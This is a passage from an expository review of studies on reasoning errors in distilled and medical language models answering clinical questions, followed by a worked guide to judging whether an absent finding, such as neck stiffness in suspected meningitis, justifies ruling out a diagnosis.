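Few other studies have tested distilled models and checked their reasoning. Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025) did both in *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors*. They gave three models lists of events from intensive-care records and asked which kinds of breathing support each patient had received, and in what order. The models were Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), Phi-4 (14 billion) and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

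Two reviewers looked for conclusions that did not follow from their premises, such as classifying a patient as invasively ventilated because the patient had not been intubated. They found reasoning errors in all three models, though they often disagreed with each other. The distilled model was the most prone to make an error and later correct it without noting the change, while Mistral Small made the fewest illogical inferences. Pungitore and colleagues did not test the Qwen model before distillation, so their results show that a distilled model can reason badly about real records but do not show that distillation was the cause.

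*Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) compared 77 models on difficult medical questions, including several distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Among the open models, those trained for both reasoning and medicine scored highest, and the best had around 70 billion parameters. Many small models did no better than random guessing, though fewer than half of earlier systems had correctly answered each question in the largest group. Because the rankings are based only on answers, clinicians can use them to choose a model whose answers they will check independently, but not to identify one whose explanations are safe to rely on.

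Medical training may also improve the accuracy of what a model writes. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compares MedGemma 4B with Gemma 3 4B, its general counterpart, on open-ended medical questions. Three physicians rated each response, and they judged the response inaccurate in 15.4% of ratings for MedGemma and 18.5% for Gemma. Google used distillation in training MedGemma, so the result suggests that training that includes distillation need not make a model's writing less accurate. However, the physicians rated whole responses, and a response can be acceptable overall despite a false step in its reasoning.

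Other comparisons favor general models. In *MedVH*, a test of models that read medical images, the medical models did better on standard tasks but produced more false or unsupported content (hallucinations). Jiang and colleagues found a similar split, but they tested one model before and after distillation, while *MedVH* compares medical models with general ones. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports that most medical models did not outperform several general ones on questions about HIV care, except MedGemma-27B, which often ranked second. The models also differed in age, size and overall ability, so the result doesn't show that medical training is ineffective.

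Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found a larger gap. The typical general model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, and the typical medical model did so 51.3% of the time. The groups were again unequal, since the medical group included Llama variants with 13 billion parameters while the general group included OpenAI's o1-preview.

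The same work contains the main evidence in favor of written reasoning. Kim and colleagues found that instructing a model to think step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons. This is consistent with the finding about distillation, because the two experiments changed different things. Kim and colleagues compared a model that reasoned in writing with the same model answering directly, whereas both of the student models that Jiang and colleagues compared wrote out their reasoning.

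Kim and colleagues used Med-HALT, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and scored each correct answer as 1 point and each wrong one as minus 0.25. Because the score depends only on the answers, a model can improve on it while making false statements in its reasoning. The finding is a good reason to let a model reason before it answers, but it provides little assurance that the steps a clinician reads are correct.

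### Changing the training

One remedy is to check the teacher's steps before a student learns from them. Jiang and colleagues cite two collections of medical traces, MedReason and ReasonMed, as examples of checking individual steps. But Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026) write in *MERLIN-DDx* that MedReason keeps intermediate steps without comparing them with an outside source before training. The two groups may disagree about what counts as a check, since MedReason uses a knowledge graph (a network of linked medical facts) to elicit factual steps.

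Neither group reports a step-error rate for a student trained on these collections, so it remains unclear whether such checks make the student's own reasoning more accurate. Any benefit is likely to be only partial, since the distilled student in the main experiment made far more errors than its teacher. Cleaner training text would keep the student from copying errors, but not from making new ones when it imitates an argument without knowing the facts.

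*MERLIN-DDx* uses records from 10,400 hospital admissions. A model extracts the patient's symptoms, ranks possible diagnoses, revises the ranking after laboratory results and predicts the diagnosis codes that the hospital recorded at discharge. At each stage a program compares the model's output with a reference, either the hospital record or WikiDoc, an online medical encyclopedia. The model gets up to four rounds of 30 attempts to pass. If every attempt fails, the training example keeps the correct output and omits the reasoning.

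Frick and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models on the results, and the models' predictions improved on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and false codes and weights rare and common codes equally. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 13.1 to 16.6 with training on the correct outputs alone, and to 20.9 with the filtered traces. In tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, stricter filtering also led to higher scores.

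Filtering did not measurably improve the reasoning. Two clinicians compared rationales from 42 admissions without knowing which had gone through filtering. They judged about 92% of the diagnostic rationales valid whether or not they had been filtered, and the program's score was almost unrelated to whether they thought a rationale supported its conclusion. The sample was too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points. The clinicians rated only the model that generated the training traces, so the accuracy of the trained students' reasoning remains unmeasured.

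This result makes sense because the program passes a diagnostic trace at the first ranking stage if the confirmed diagnosis is ranked first or second, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. The process therefore checks answers more often than ordinary filtering does, but it doesn't check the reasoning between them.

The final stage may even weaken the connection between reasoning and answer. Frick and colleagues changed the answers in more than 99% of the accepted coding traces to match the hospital's codes, but the reasoning still ended with a summary of the model's original answer. A student model trained on these traces could learn that its answer need not follow from its reasoning.

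The training that improved Qwen3-32B's coding also made it put the confirmed diagnosis first in its differential much less often (36.0% of cases, down from 50.5%), although the diagnosis was among its first three more often (76.8%, up from 70.3%). A clinician using that model should treat its list as a set of candidates and give little weight to the order.

*MedThink*, the method in which a teacher writes corrections for a student's wrong answers, has weaker support. Su and colleagues scored only the student's answers, not its reasoning. Their headline accuracy of 56.4% on digestive diseases combines 755 questions used in training with 200 test questions. On the test questions alone, the student answered 112 correctly before training and 116 after *MedThink*, a difference that could be chance. A rival method that mixed correct and incorrect examples reached 122. The teacher and student in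 this experiment were the same model, so the teacher's corrections could add little medical knowledge.

Tests on general medical questions suggest that careless correction can seriously reduce a model's accuracy. On CMExam, a Chinese medical exam, accuracy fell from 22.4% to 10% when the second round of training used only corrected answers, and to 6% after repeated rounds of feedback. *MedThink* reached 27.3%, but two other methods scored 35% and 49%.

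Jiang and colleagues tried one change to the fine-tuning and measured its effect on steps. They froze a group of the student's layers near those that control cautious words such as "may" and "possibly", in case distillation had damaged them. The step-error rate was 43.7% with those layers frozen and 44.3% with none frozen, a difference within the noise. Of these changes, therefore, only leaving out answer-hinted traces has measured evidence of making a distilled student's steps more accurate, and most of the decline remained after it.

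## Errors in differential diagnoses and ruled-out diseases

Clinicians with little time need to know which parts of a reasoning trace to check first. Jiang and colleagues sorted the steps of their traces by type and found the highest error rate in steps where the distilled student model proposes or weighs diagnoses. However, much of that excess disappeared when they hid the correct answer from the judge model.

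### Error rates by type of step

A program searched each step for keywords in a fixed order and applied the first label that matched. It looked for words of correction (such as "however" or "wait"), then conclusion (such as "therefore" or "the answer is"), then elimination ("rule out", "less likely" or an option letter), and then words that open or weigh a diagnosis ("differential", "could be", "consider"). It put headings and other very short steps in a separate group and counted everything else as a plain factual claim.

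The error rate in steps that open or weigh a diagnosis rose by 30.7 percentage points, from 31.1% before distillation to 61.8% after. In the other types of steps, it rose by 15.6 to 20.4 points.

The order in which the program searches for phrases affects what these numbers mean for ruled-out diseases. "Pulmonary embolism is less likely because her legs are not swollen" weighs a diagnosis, but the program classifies it as elimination because it contains "less likely". If the same sentence began with "However", the program would classify it as a correction. Many steps that rule a disease out therefore fall outside the group with the 61.8% error rate. Distillation also changed the student's wording, which may have moved some steps between groups. For these reasons, Jiang and colleagues use the sorting to locate errors and not for their main estimate.

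The error rate rose because the distilled student wrote fewer sound diagnostic steps, while the number of erroneous ones per trace hardly changed. Steps that propose, eliminate or correct fell from 26.0% of the base student's steps to 23.8% of the distilled student's, or from about 2.3 to 1.7 per trace. Most of the additional errors in the distilled student's traces must therefore be in other steps, where a reader who checks only the differential will miss them. They are probably in plain factual claims, which it wrote more often than the base student did.

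### What changed when the judge could not see the answer

The judge's knowledge of the correct option matters most for steps about a differential. Suppose the answer is pulmonary embolism and a step reads "Pneumonia could explain her low oxygen level". The sentence is true, but a judge who knows that the patient does not have pneumonia may mark it as an error. The table compares the main audit with the 500-question check in which the judge could not see the answer key.

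| Steps | Answer key | Error rate, before → after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Open or weigh a diagnosis | Visible | 31.1% → 61.8% |
| Open or weigh a diagnosis | Hidden | 33.2% → 43.3% |
| All steps | Visible | 30.6% → 50.3% |
| All steps | Hidden | 28.8% → 46.2% |

The increase in the diagnostic steps was only a third as large when the key was hidden. Averaged by question, it was 8.0 points, with a p-value of 0.071. This means that if distillation had no effect on these steps, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100. The usual cut-off is 5 in 100, so the result is not statistically significant. But it does not rule out a real increase, which the smaller sample made harder to detect.

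Hiding the key barely changed the overall increase. Under the stricter test, the diagnostic steps worsened by 10.1 points, compared with 17.4 for the average step, so there is no good evidence that distillation damages the differential more than the rest of the trace.

Almost all of the change came from the distilled student, whose rate fell from 61.8% to 43.3% when the judge no longer had the answer key. With the key, the judge may have been marking down reasonable candidates, but the student may also have committed to wrong candidates more firmly. For example, "The most likely diagnosis is pneumonia" is false if the patient has an embolism, but a judge without the key could easily accept it. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

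Other checks don't settle the question either. The two smaller judges agreed more on diagnostic and elimination steps than on factual claims (a kappa of about 0.52 against 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so diagnostic steps aren't unusually hard to label consistently. But both judges knew the answer and could share a bias. The clinical experts labelled only 30 steps of each type from each model, so a difference between two such groups has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points, which is too wide to confirm or rule out a special problem with the differential.

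The judge, which did not see the answer key, found an error in about four in ten of the distilled student's diagnostic steps. That is reason enough for clinicians to check these steps, regardless of how much distillation contributed to the errors.

### Errors toward the end of a trace

Even before distillation, errors were much more common late in a trace: the base student's error rate rose from 8.9% in the first fifth to 46.0% in the last. Early steps often restate the case, which requires little medical knowledge, while later ones involve interpreting findings and comparing options. After distillation, more than half of the steps in the last fifth contained an error by this judge's count, so a clinician who skips to the end of a trace reads its least accurate part.

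*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of system. The system's hallucination score rose from 0.113 at step 4 to 0.156 at step 5 and 0.392 beyond step 6. The paper recommends four steps as a practical upper limit, but harder cases may need more steps, and shortening their traces would not make them easier. It also found that 12.4% of the traces were coherent and well structured but reached the wrong answer. These traces had a hallucination score of 0.425, compared with 0.029 for the high-quality group, so a well-organized trace can still contain invented medical facts.

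The steps before the first serious error can still be useful. In *MedEvo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an auditor model found the first error that mattered in a failed trace. The student model kept the earlier steps and rewrote the rest after a hint that did not reveal the answer. For an error in the differential, the hint might be to compare the candidates on a feature that separates them. Training on the repaired traces, together with the student's own correct ones, raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven medical image tests from 65.6% to 69.1%, compared with 66.9% after training on a teacher's solutions. These scores measure only the answers, but they suggest that sound early steps are worth keeping when a later step is wrong.

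### Five faults in diagnostic reasoning

In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old woman becomes suddenly breathless five days after a knee replacement. Her oxygen level is low, her chest X-ray is clear and her legs are not swollen. Pulmonary embolism belongs at or near the top of the differential. The table shows how a model's reasoning trace could go wrong.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
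| False exclusion | A step rules a disease out on grounds that do not rule it out. | "Her legs are not swollen, so this is not an embolism." Many patients with an embolism have normal-looking legs. |
| Distorted differential | The list omits a serious candidate, misstates how a finding bears on the candidates, or ranks them wrongly. | "The clear X-ray favors pneumonia over embolism." It favors embolism. |
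| Overstated association | A real link between a finding and a disease becomes a certainty. | "Sudden breathlessness after surgery means embolism." A heart attack or a partly collapsed lung can also cause it. |
| Anchoring | A first impression persists despite evidence against it. | Her records mention asthma, and the trace keeps to that explanation although she has no wheeze and her inhaler has not helped. |
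| Premature closure | The trace settles on a diagnosis before adequately checking it. | Her heart tracing shows atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. The trace accepts this as the whole explanation without considering whether an embolism set it off. |

The definitions of anchoring and premature closure follow *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), which adapts them from research on doctors' errors. It also describes the opposite fault, a very broad list of diagnoses with no attempt to rank them. Its reviewers judged each error against the information available to the model at the time, which is a sensible rule for reading a trace too. Asthma was a reasonable first thought for this patient, and holding to it became anchoring only after the wheeze was found to be missing and the inhaler failed.

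A reader can often spot a false exclusion or an overstated association in a single sentence, but anchoring, premature closure and omitted diagnoses usually show up only across the whole trace. Jiang and colleagues gave Kimi-K2.6 one step at a time to audit, so their error rates largely leave out these faults. A trace can therefore omit the most important diagnosis even if every step passes the audit.

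### How a false exclusion can still lead to the right answer

Suppose an exam question about the same woman lists pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, asthma and heart attack as options. The model might reject heart attack in its trace because she has no chest pain. That is a false exclusion, since some patients have a heart attack without chest pain, but it removes a wrong option and so helps the model reach the right answer, embolism. The model can exclude any of the three wrong options for a bad reason without lowering its score.

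A model can also recover from a false exclusion. Its trace might rule out embolism because the patient's legs look normal, then return to it when nothing else better explains the low oxygen level and clear X-ray. The answer is right, but the false statement about her legs remains in the trace. In other traces, the model has already settled on an answer before the false exclusion appears, so the error doesn't affect it.

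If a system decides by vote and 40 of 64 reasoning traces choose embolism, it answers correctly even if many of the other 24 wrongly excluded it. A false exclusion in one trace therefore has little effect on the vote, but a clinician may be reading that trace.

These errors matter more in a clinic than on a multiple-choice exam, because a patient may have two of the listed diagnoses or none of them. A clinician who accepts a bad reason for dismissing a heart attack might not order the test that would find it.

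### The same faults in large general models

Large general models make many of these errors too, so distillation can't be their only cause. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 100 MedQA questions. The model answered 93 correctly, and a clinician reviewed the seven failures.

The model also wrongly ruled out a treatment, as it did with diseases. A five-week-old infant, born prematurely, had a blood vessel near the heart that had not closed after birth. The model dismissed indomethacin, a drug that can close the vessel, because of the infant's age alone and chose surgery. In another case, a patient with porphyria cutanea tarda, a blistering skin disease, had normal ferritin (a marker of stored iron). The model counted this against removing blood, the standard treatment, although that can work even when iron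 stores are normal.

Moëll and colleagues describe a third failure as anchoring. A three-week-old was vomiting bile, and they say the model fixated on duodenal atresia, a complete blockage of the gut that normally causes symptoms much earlier. But they also report that the model's reasoning trace settled on the correct option before the model gave the wrong one. This mismatch between reasoning and answer makes anchoring a doubtful explanation. The study covers seven failures reviewed by one clinician, so it is more useful for examples than for estimating how often such errors occur.

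*Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) examined the answers of OpenAI's o1 to all 1,273 MedQA test questions. o1 got 63 wrong, but 26 of those questions (41%) lacked an essential figure or had an ambiguity that the original publisher had since corrected. Jiang and colleagues used the same test set, so some of their judge's labels may rest on faulty questions. However, those 26 questions are only 2% of the set, and both student models were tested on them.

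The largest group of confirmed failures, 11 of 37, involved misjudging the importance of a finding. In one, the model gave too much weight to a 76-year-old man's asbestos exposure and too little to the signs of lung cancer. He had weight loss, anemia and a long history of heavy smoking. Premature closure accounted for only one of o1's failures. On the same questions, it accounted for three of o3-mini's 19 failures and three of DeepSeek-R1's 23. Each failed trace received only one label, so these counts may leave out other faults in the same trace.

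The study also contains a clear false exclusion by GPT-4.5. The patient had a condition linked to poor absorption of vitamin E, and the correct option was "hemolytic anemia and ataxia", which vitamin E deficiency can cause. GPT-4.5 associated ataxia (poor coordination) with inherited disorders and eliminated the option. This error showed up in the score because the excluded option was the right answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses "silent failures", in which wrong reasoning happens to reach a right answer. The step audit of the distilled student was able to find errors of this kind.

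*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested early differentials and final diagnoses by taking 21 general models through 29 standard cases in stages. The models often failed more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions but did best on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports that every model reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information.

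The 80% figure overstates the problem because a response failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judges each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Rao and colleagues' regression of accuracy gives a smaller gap, with differential questions about 21 points below final-diagnosis questions.

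Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas clinicians preserve uncertainty. The scoring doesn't establish this, because a list with one extra disease fails just as a list with only one disease does. They also left optional reasoning settings off and did not test clinicians on the same questions. Their study better supports the finding that a good final diagnosis is weak evidence of a good early differential, even in large models.

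### Trace length as a sign of error

In the DeepSeek-R1 study, traces averaged 8,118 characters when the answer was wrong and 3,648 when it was right (p = 0.032). Moëll and colleagues suggest 5,000 characters as a practical threshold for confidence. If lengths in each group follow a bell curve with the published averages and spreads, about 24 of the 93 right answers and 5 of the 7 wrong ones would have traces longer than 5,000 characters. About one in six long traces would then be wrong, compared with about one in 35 short ones. Length would help decide which traces to check first, but most long traces would still end in the right answer.

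*Medmarks* (2026) supports the general pattern with a much broader comparison. Small and large reasoning models from several developers typically wrote more on questions they got wrong. Some of these responses were runaway text. One model, Mirothinker 1.5 30B, reached the limit of 32,000 tokens in 13% of its evaluations.

Reasoning traces are longer partly because the questions are harder. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) compared four models' answers to the same items with and without written reasoning. On the items with the longest reasoning, the models also did worse when they answered directly, so those items were harder. But written reasoning also hurt performance more as it got longer, which difficulty alone does not easily explain. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) gives an example of how extra reasoning can do harm. Asked for the longest cranial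 nerve, a model correctly chose the vagus when it answered directly. When it reasoned in writing, it brought in the combined length of the trigeminal nerve's branches and changed its answer.

For distilled models, trace length is a much weaker guide to accuracy, so a short trace should not reassure a reader. Liu and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found no significant correlation between the length of a trace and its accuracy or number of hallucinations. On MedQA, the model averaged 2.6 hallucinated claims per trace. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, distillation made the traces shorter while their error rate rose.

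Clinicians also can't interpret a character count the same way for every model. On the 37 hard questions, DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 11,055 characters and o3-mini's averaged 1,319, although o3-mini answered more of the questions correctly.

### Which faults distillation makes worse

Large general models also anchor, close a diagnosis prematurely, exclude diseases wrongly and misjudge findings, so a clinician should expect these errors from any model. The evidence that distillation worsens errors is strongest for false medical statements within a step, such as the confusion between diluting and concentrating urine. Jiang and colleagues write that many of the degraded steps distort a differential, overstate an association or contain a false exclusion, but they do not count these faults separately.

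The other measurements give no sign that distillation increases premature closure. Both students settled on an answer early, but the distilled one did so slightly later and corrected itself in 8.2% of steps, up from 6.8%.

Imitating worked solutions may also do little to teach a model to form a differential. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, divided 1,238 MedQA cases into stages, such as history, examination and laboratory results. At each stage, a model had to list the suspected disorders using only the information given so far. They scored the lists with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and unwarranted diagnoses. At the first scored stage, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.22 before training and 0.23 after training on worked solutions to cases from the same collection.

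Models trained on clinician-reviewed lists for each stage scored 0.04 to 0.11 higher overall than models trained on the worked solutions. Some of this advantage likely came from the test using the same staged format as the training, although Choi and colleagues' control tests suggest that the models learned more than the format. Either way, a model that has only imitated complete solutions has had little practice at the task a clinician faces early on, when several diagnoses are still possible and the deciding test result has not come back.

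## How to check a ruled-out diagnosis

Reasoning traces often rule out a disease in a single sentence, such as "this is not disease X, because finding Y is absent". A clinician can check this with simple arithmetic, using the published sensitivity and specificity of Y and a rough estimate of how likely X was beforehand. The sentence is a false exclusion if Y is common in X but not essential to it. The arithmetic shows how common Y must be in X before its absence makes X much less likely.

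### How far an absent finding lowers the probability

The sensitivity of a finding is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding. Its specificity is the share of patients without the disease who lack it. The negative likelihood ratio compares how often the finding is absent in the two groups:

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

If the ratio is 1, the finding is missing equally often with and without the disease, so its absence is no evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence against the disease. The ratio applies to odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

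odds after = odds before × negative likelihood ratio

Suppose the disease starts at a probability of 20%, which is odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. If a finding has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 60%, the likelihood ratio for its absence is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. When the finding is absent, the odds fall to 0.125 and the probability to 0.125/1.125, or about 11%. With a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 40%, the ratio is 0.02/0.40 = 0.05, so the odds fall to 0.0125 and the probability to about 1.2%. This calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease.

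| | Sensitivity 70%, specificity 60% | Sensitivity 98%, specificity 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease who lack the finding | 60 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Patients without the disease who lack the finding | 480 of 800 | 320 of 800 |
| Share with the disease among all who lack the finding | 60/540 = 11% | 4/324 = 1.2% |

A trace could use the same words to rule out the disease in both cases, but the conclusion would be wrong for one patient in 9 in the first case and one in 81 in the second.

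Whether a disease can be ruled out depends on the finding's sensitivity, its specificity and the starting probability of the disease. Nunes de Alencar (2026) notes that medical teaching still uses the mnemonic "Snout", for the rule that the absence of a sensitive finding rules a disease out. But a finding with 90% sensitivity and 20% specificity has a ratio of 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, no better than the weaker finding in the table. If the starting probability is 60%, even a ratio of 0.05 leaves a 7% probability of disease.

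### Neck stiffness in suspected meningitis

Meningitis is an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, and a stiff neck is one of its best-known signs. Attia, Hatala and colleagues (1999) reviewed ten studies of adults in *Does This Adult Patient Have Acute Meningitis?* They estimated the sensitivity of neck stiffness at 70% (95% confidence interval 58% to 82%), so about three in ten adults with meningitis did not have a stiff neck.

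The review can't supply a pooled likelihood ratio for neck stiffness, because nine of its ten studies looked back through the records of patients with meningitis and had no comparison group. The tenth, a 1991 study of 54 patients with fever and headache, found a sensitivity of 15% and a specificity of 100%, for a negative likelihood ratio of 0.85. *The Diagnostic Accuracy of Kernig's Sign, Brudzinski's Sign, and Nuchal Rigidity* (Thomas, Hasbun and colleagues, 2002) reported on 297 adults with suspected meningitis. Clinicians examined them before the lumbar puncture, in which a needle draws spinal fluid from the lower back. According to NEJM's summary, 24 of the 80 patients with meningitis had a stiff neck, as did 69 of the 217 without it. The sensitivity was therefore 30% and the specificity 68%, for a negative likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.68, or about 1.03.

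In that emergency department, the absence of a stiff neck was no evidence against meningitis. Overall, 27% of the patients had the disease, and so did 56 of the 204 without a stiff neck, which is also 27%. Kernig's sign, pain or resistance when the examiner straightens the patient's knee with the hip bent, was present in about 5% of patients both with and without meningitis, so a trace that also cites a negative Kernig's sign provides no further evidence against the disease.

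The sensitivities of 70% and 30% differ partly because the studies included different kinds of patients. Most of the studies in the 1999 review were of bacterial meningitis, while Thomas and colleagues counted anyone with a slightly raised white cell count in the spinal fluid or higher. Zepf (2002), in *Accuracy of Bedside Examination for Meningitis*, points out that Kernig and Brudzinski described their signs when most cases were tuberculous or bacterial, and that the newer study used genetic tests to identify viral cases. For bacterial meningitis, 70% still seems about right. Drost, Schepers and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes of adults with community-acquired bacterial meningitis in the Netherlands*, found neck stiffness in 72% of the patients for whom doctors had recorded whether it was present.

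The 70% sensitivity and 68% specificity give a negative likelihood ratio of 0.44, which would lower a 20% probability of meningitis to about 10%. The confidence interval for the sensitivity gives a range of 6% to 13%. The estimate is rough because the sensitivity and specificity come from different groups of patients, but all of these probabilities are too high to justify "no neck stiffness, so not meningitis".

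Specificity also depends on which other disease the patient might have. NICE's *Evidence review for symptoms and signs associated with bacterial meningitis* (2024) classes neck stiffness in adults as moderately sensitive but not specific, which it defines as a specificity below 50%. The adult studies compared bacterial meningitis with viral and other kinds, which can also stiffen the neck. With a sensitivity of 70%, the negative likelihood ratio would be above 0.6, so a supple neck is even weaker evidence against bacterial meningitis when the alternative is viral meningitis.

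### Questions to ask about an exclusion

A reader who finds a dismissed disease in a trace can ask these questions in order:

1. Did anyone look for Y, or does the record just not mention it?
2. How often do patients with X have Y, and how often do patients without X have it?
3. Does this patient differ from those in the studies, for example in age, immune state or how early they came in?
4. How dangerous would it be to miss X?
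5. Which test would settle it?

**Absent or unrecorded.** A language model has only the text of the case. If the notes don't mention the neck, the model can still write "no neck stiffness", as if someone had examined the neck and found it normal. Such gaps are common even in research. Of the 2,974 adults in the Dutch study, 271 had no recorded result for neck stiffness. If all 271 had supple necks, the sign's sensitivity would be 66% instead of 72%. *Diagnostic accuracy of clinical symptoms and signs in children with meningitis* (Amarilyo, Alper and colleagues, 2011) covered 108 children, and 28% of them had no record of whether signs of meningeal irritation were present, according to BestBETs' *Are meningeal irritation signs reliable in diagnosing meningitis in children?*

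A diagnosis can be wrongly ruled out when a finding is missing from the notes because nobody looked for it. The stronger finding in the table has 98% sensitivity and 40% specificity. If clinicians look for it in only half of their patients and record it only when they find it, the notes will omit it for 51% of patients with the disease and 70% of those without. The likelihood ratio for a missing entry is then 0.51/0.70 = 0.73, which lowers a 20% probability of disease to only about 15%. If clinicians had checked and confirmed that the finding was absent, the probability would fall to 1.2%.

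Sometimes a clinician checks for a sign but can't get a reliable result. NICE's *Symptoms and signs in babies, children and young people* warns that neck stiffness is harder to identify in babies, and that medicines for fever can hide a raised temperature. "No fever" is therefore weaker evidence against a diagnosis if the patient took paracetamol on the way to the hospital.

A reader should independently look up how often the finding occurs in patients with and without the disease, because a trace may repeat an outdated claim. The jolt test for meningitis is an example. The patient turns their head from side to side two or three times a second, and the test is positive if this makes an existing headache worse. In the 1991 study, it was positive in 33 of 34 patients with raised white cells in the spinal fluid and in 8 of 20 without. The negative likelihood ratio was 0.05, and Attia and colleagues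 concluded that a negative test essentially excludes meningitis.

In 2020, Cochrane's *Jolt accentuation of headache as a test for acute meningitis* combined nine studies with 1,161 participants. It found a sensitivity of 65.3% and a specificity of 70.4%, which give a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.49. If the chance of meningitis is 20% before the test, a negative result lowers it to 1.2% on the old figures and 11% on the new ones, as in the two invented cases above. The new figures are also uncertain, since the reviewers rated the evidence as very low certainty and the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 37% to 86%. Even so, a negative jolt test is not enough on its own to rule out meningitis, and a model that learned the older claim could still produce a fluent explanation that rules it out on this test alone.

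A pooled average may not apply to a patient who differs from those studied. In the studies that Attia and colleagues pooled, the sensitivity of neck stiffness ranged from 15% to 92%. The lowest figure came from the 1991 study, which excluded patients with confusion or focal neurological signs. An alert patient who comes in early may resemble the patients in that study more than the average patient in the pooled studies.

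The patient's immune state also matters. The 1999 review left out studies made up mostly of immunocompromised adults, but 31% of the Dutch patients were immunocompromised by Drost and colleagues' definition, which includes diabetes. Among patients infected with *Listeria*, a bacterium that often affects people with weak immunity, 66% were immunocompromised, only 60% had a stiff neck, and 32% died. Neck stiffness may be useless as a sign after brain surgery. *Early diagnostic strategy for central nervous system bacterial infections after neurosurgery* reports that it scored 0.52 at separating infected from uninfected patients, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

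In the children's study, 65% of children with meningitis had a stiff neck, as did 33% of those without it, so the likelihood ratio for not having a stiff neck was about 0.52 (35% divided by 67%). That is close to the adult estimate, but the study excluded babies whose soft spot had not yet closed, so its result doesn't justify ruling out meningitis in a young infant.

**The danger of a miss.** How low the probability of a disease must be before a clinician rules it out depends on how much harm a missed case would do. In the Dutch study, 17% of the patients died, and 55% of the survivors with follow-up at discharge had lasting neurological problems. A lumbar puncture is invasive and can cause a headache. Suppose that missing a case does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary lumbar puncture, and that the puncture would detect every case. Testing then does more good than harm whenever the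 probability of disease is above 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%, so it is justified at 11% but not at 1.2%. The figure of 50 is an illustration, and clinicians will differ about it. For a disease that can safely wait a few days, 11% might be low enough to stop testing.

For bacterial meningitis, NICE's *Rationale and impact* describes lumbar puncture as the only test that can directly confirm the diagnosis. The guideline committee also advised against using any single blood test to rule the disease out, so a trace that replaces "no neck stiffness" with "normal C-reactive protein" (a blood marker of inflammation) still lacks adequate grounds for ruling it out. Antibiotics can affect the spinal fluid results, so a reader should check whether the patient received them before the lumbar puncture.

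### When a quick exclusion is legitimate

A short exclusion can be sound. Attia and colleagues found two studies in which 99% to 100% of adults with bacterial meningitis had at least one of three signs: fever, a stiff neck or an altered mental state. The studies don't give a specificity, but it doesn't need to be high. Even if only 20% of patients without meningitis lacked all three signs, the negative likelihood ratio would be at most 0.01/0.20 = 0.05. "No fever, a supple neck and a clear mind, so meningitis is very unlikely" is therefore a reasonable step for a healthy adult who already seemed at low risk.

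Attia and colleagues limit this use of the examination to low-risk patients and say that high-risk patients often need to go straight to lumbar puncture. NICE's committee is more cautious, emphasizing that the absence of one or more signs is not enough to rule out bacterial meningitis, and that babies, older adults and people who come in early can present differently. NICE's advice is safer to follow for these patients.

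Readers should watch for the phrase "the classic triad is absent", which can mean that the patient has none of the three signs or only that at least one is missing. Only 39% of the Dutch patients had all three. An incomplete triad therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.61, however specific the triad is, and is only weak evidence against the diagnosis.

Several absent findings can together be good evidence against a diagnosis, though weaker than multiplying their likelihood ratios suggests. Attia and colleagues give fever a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 45%, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.33. Multiplying this by the 0.44 for neck stiffness gives 0.15, which would lower a 20% probability to 3.5%. But the calculation assumes the two signs are absent independently of each other. An early infection or a weak immune response could suppress both, in which case the true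 probability is higher.

A weak finding can also be enough to rule out a disease that was very unlikely from the start. A likelihood ratio of 0.5 lowers a probability of 1% to 0.5%, and few clinicians would investigate further without another reason. A good trace would give the low starting probability as the main reason for ruling out the disease. The other easy case is a negative result from a test that reliably detects the disease, provided that the clinician did the test at the right time.

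### Checking the rest of the differential

The diagnosis can be wrong even if every exclusion is sound, because the trace may omit the right disease. Suppose a 50-year-old man has a sudden, severe headache, vomiting and a stiff neck, and the trace lists only meningitis and migraine, excludes migraine, and gives meningitis as the diagnosis. Elimination works only if the list is complete, and this list omits subarachnoid hemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can kill quickly. A reader should check whether any dangerous disease that fits the case is missing from the list.

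The next step is to check whether each finding that the trace cites for its favored disease fits the other possible diagnoses equally well. According to Empendium, an online medical textbook, neck stiffness and related signs can also come from a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a tumor or an extensive stroke. They can also occur with a high fever from an infection elsewhere in the body.

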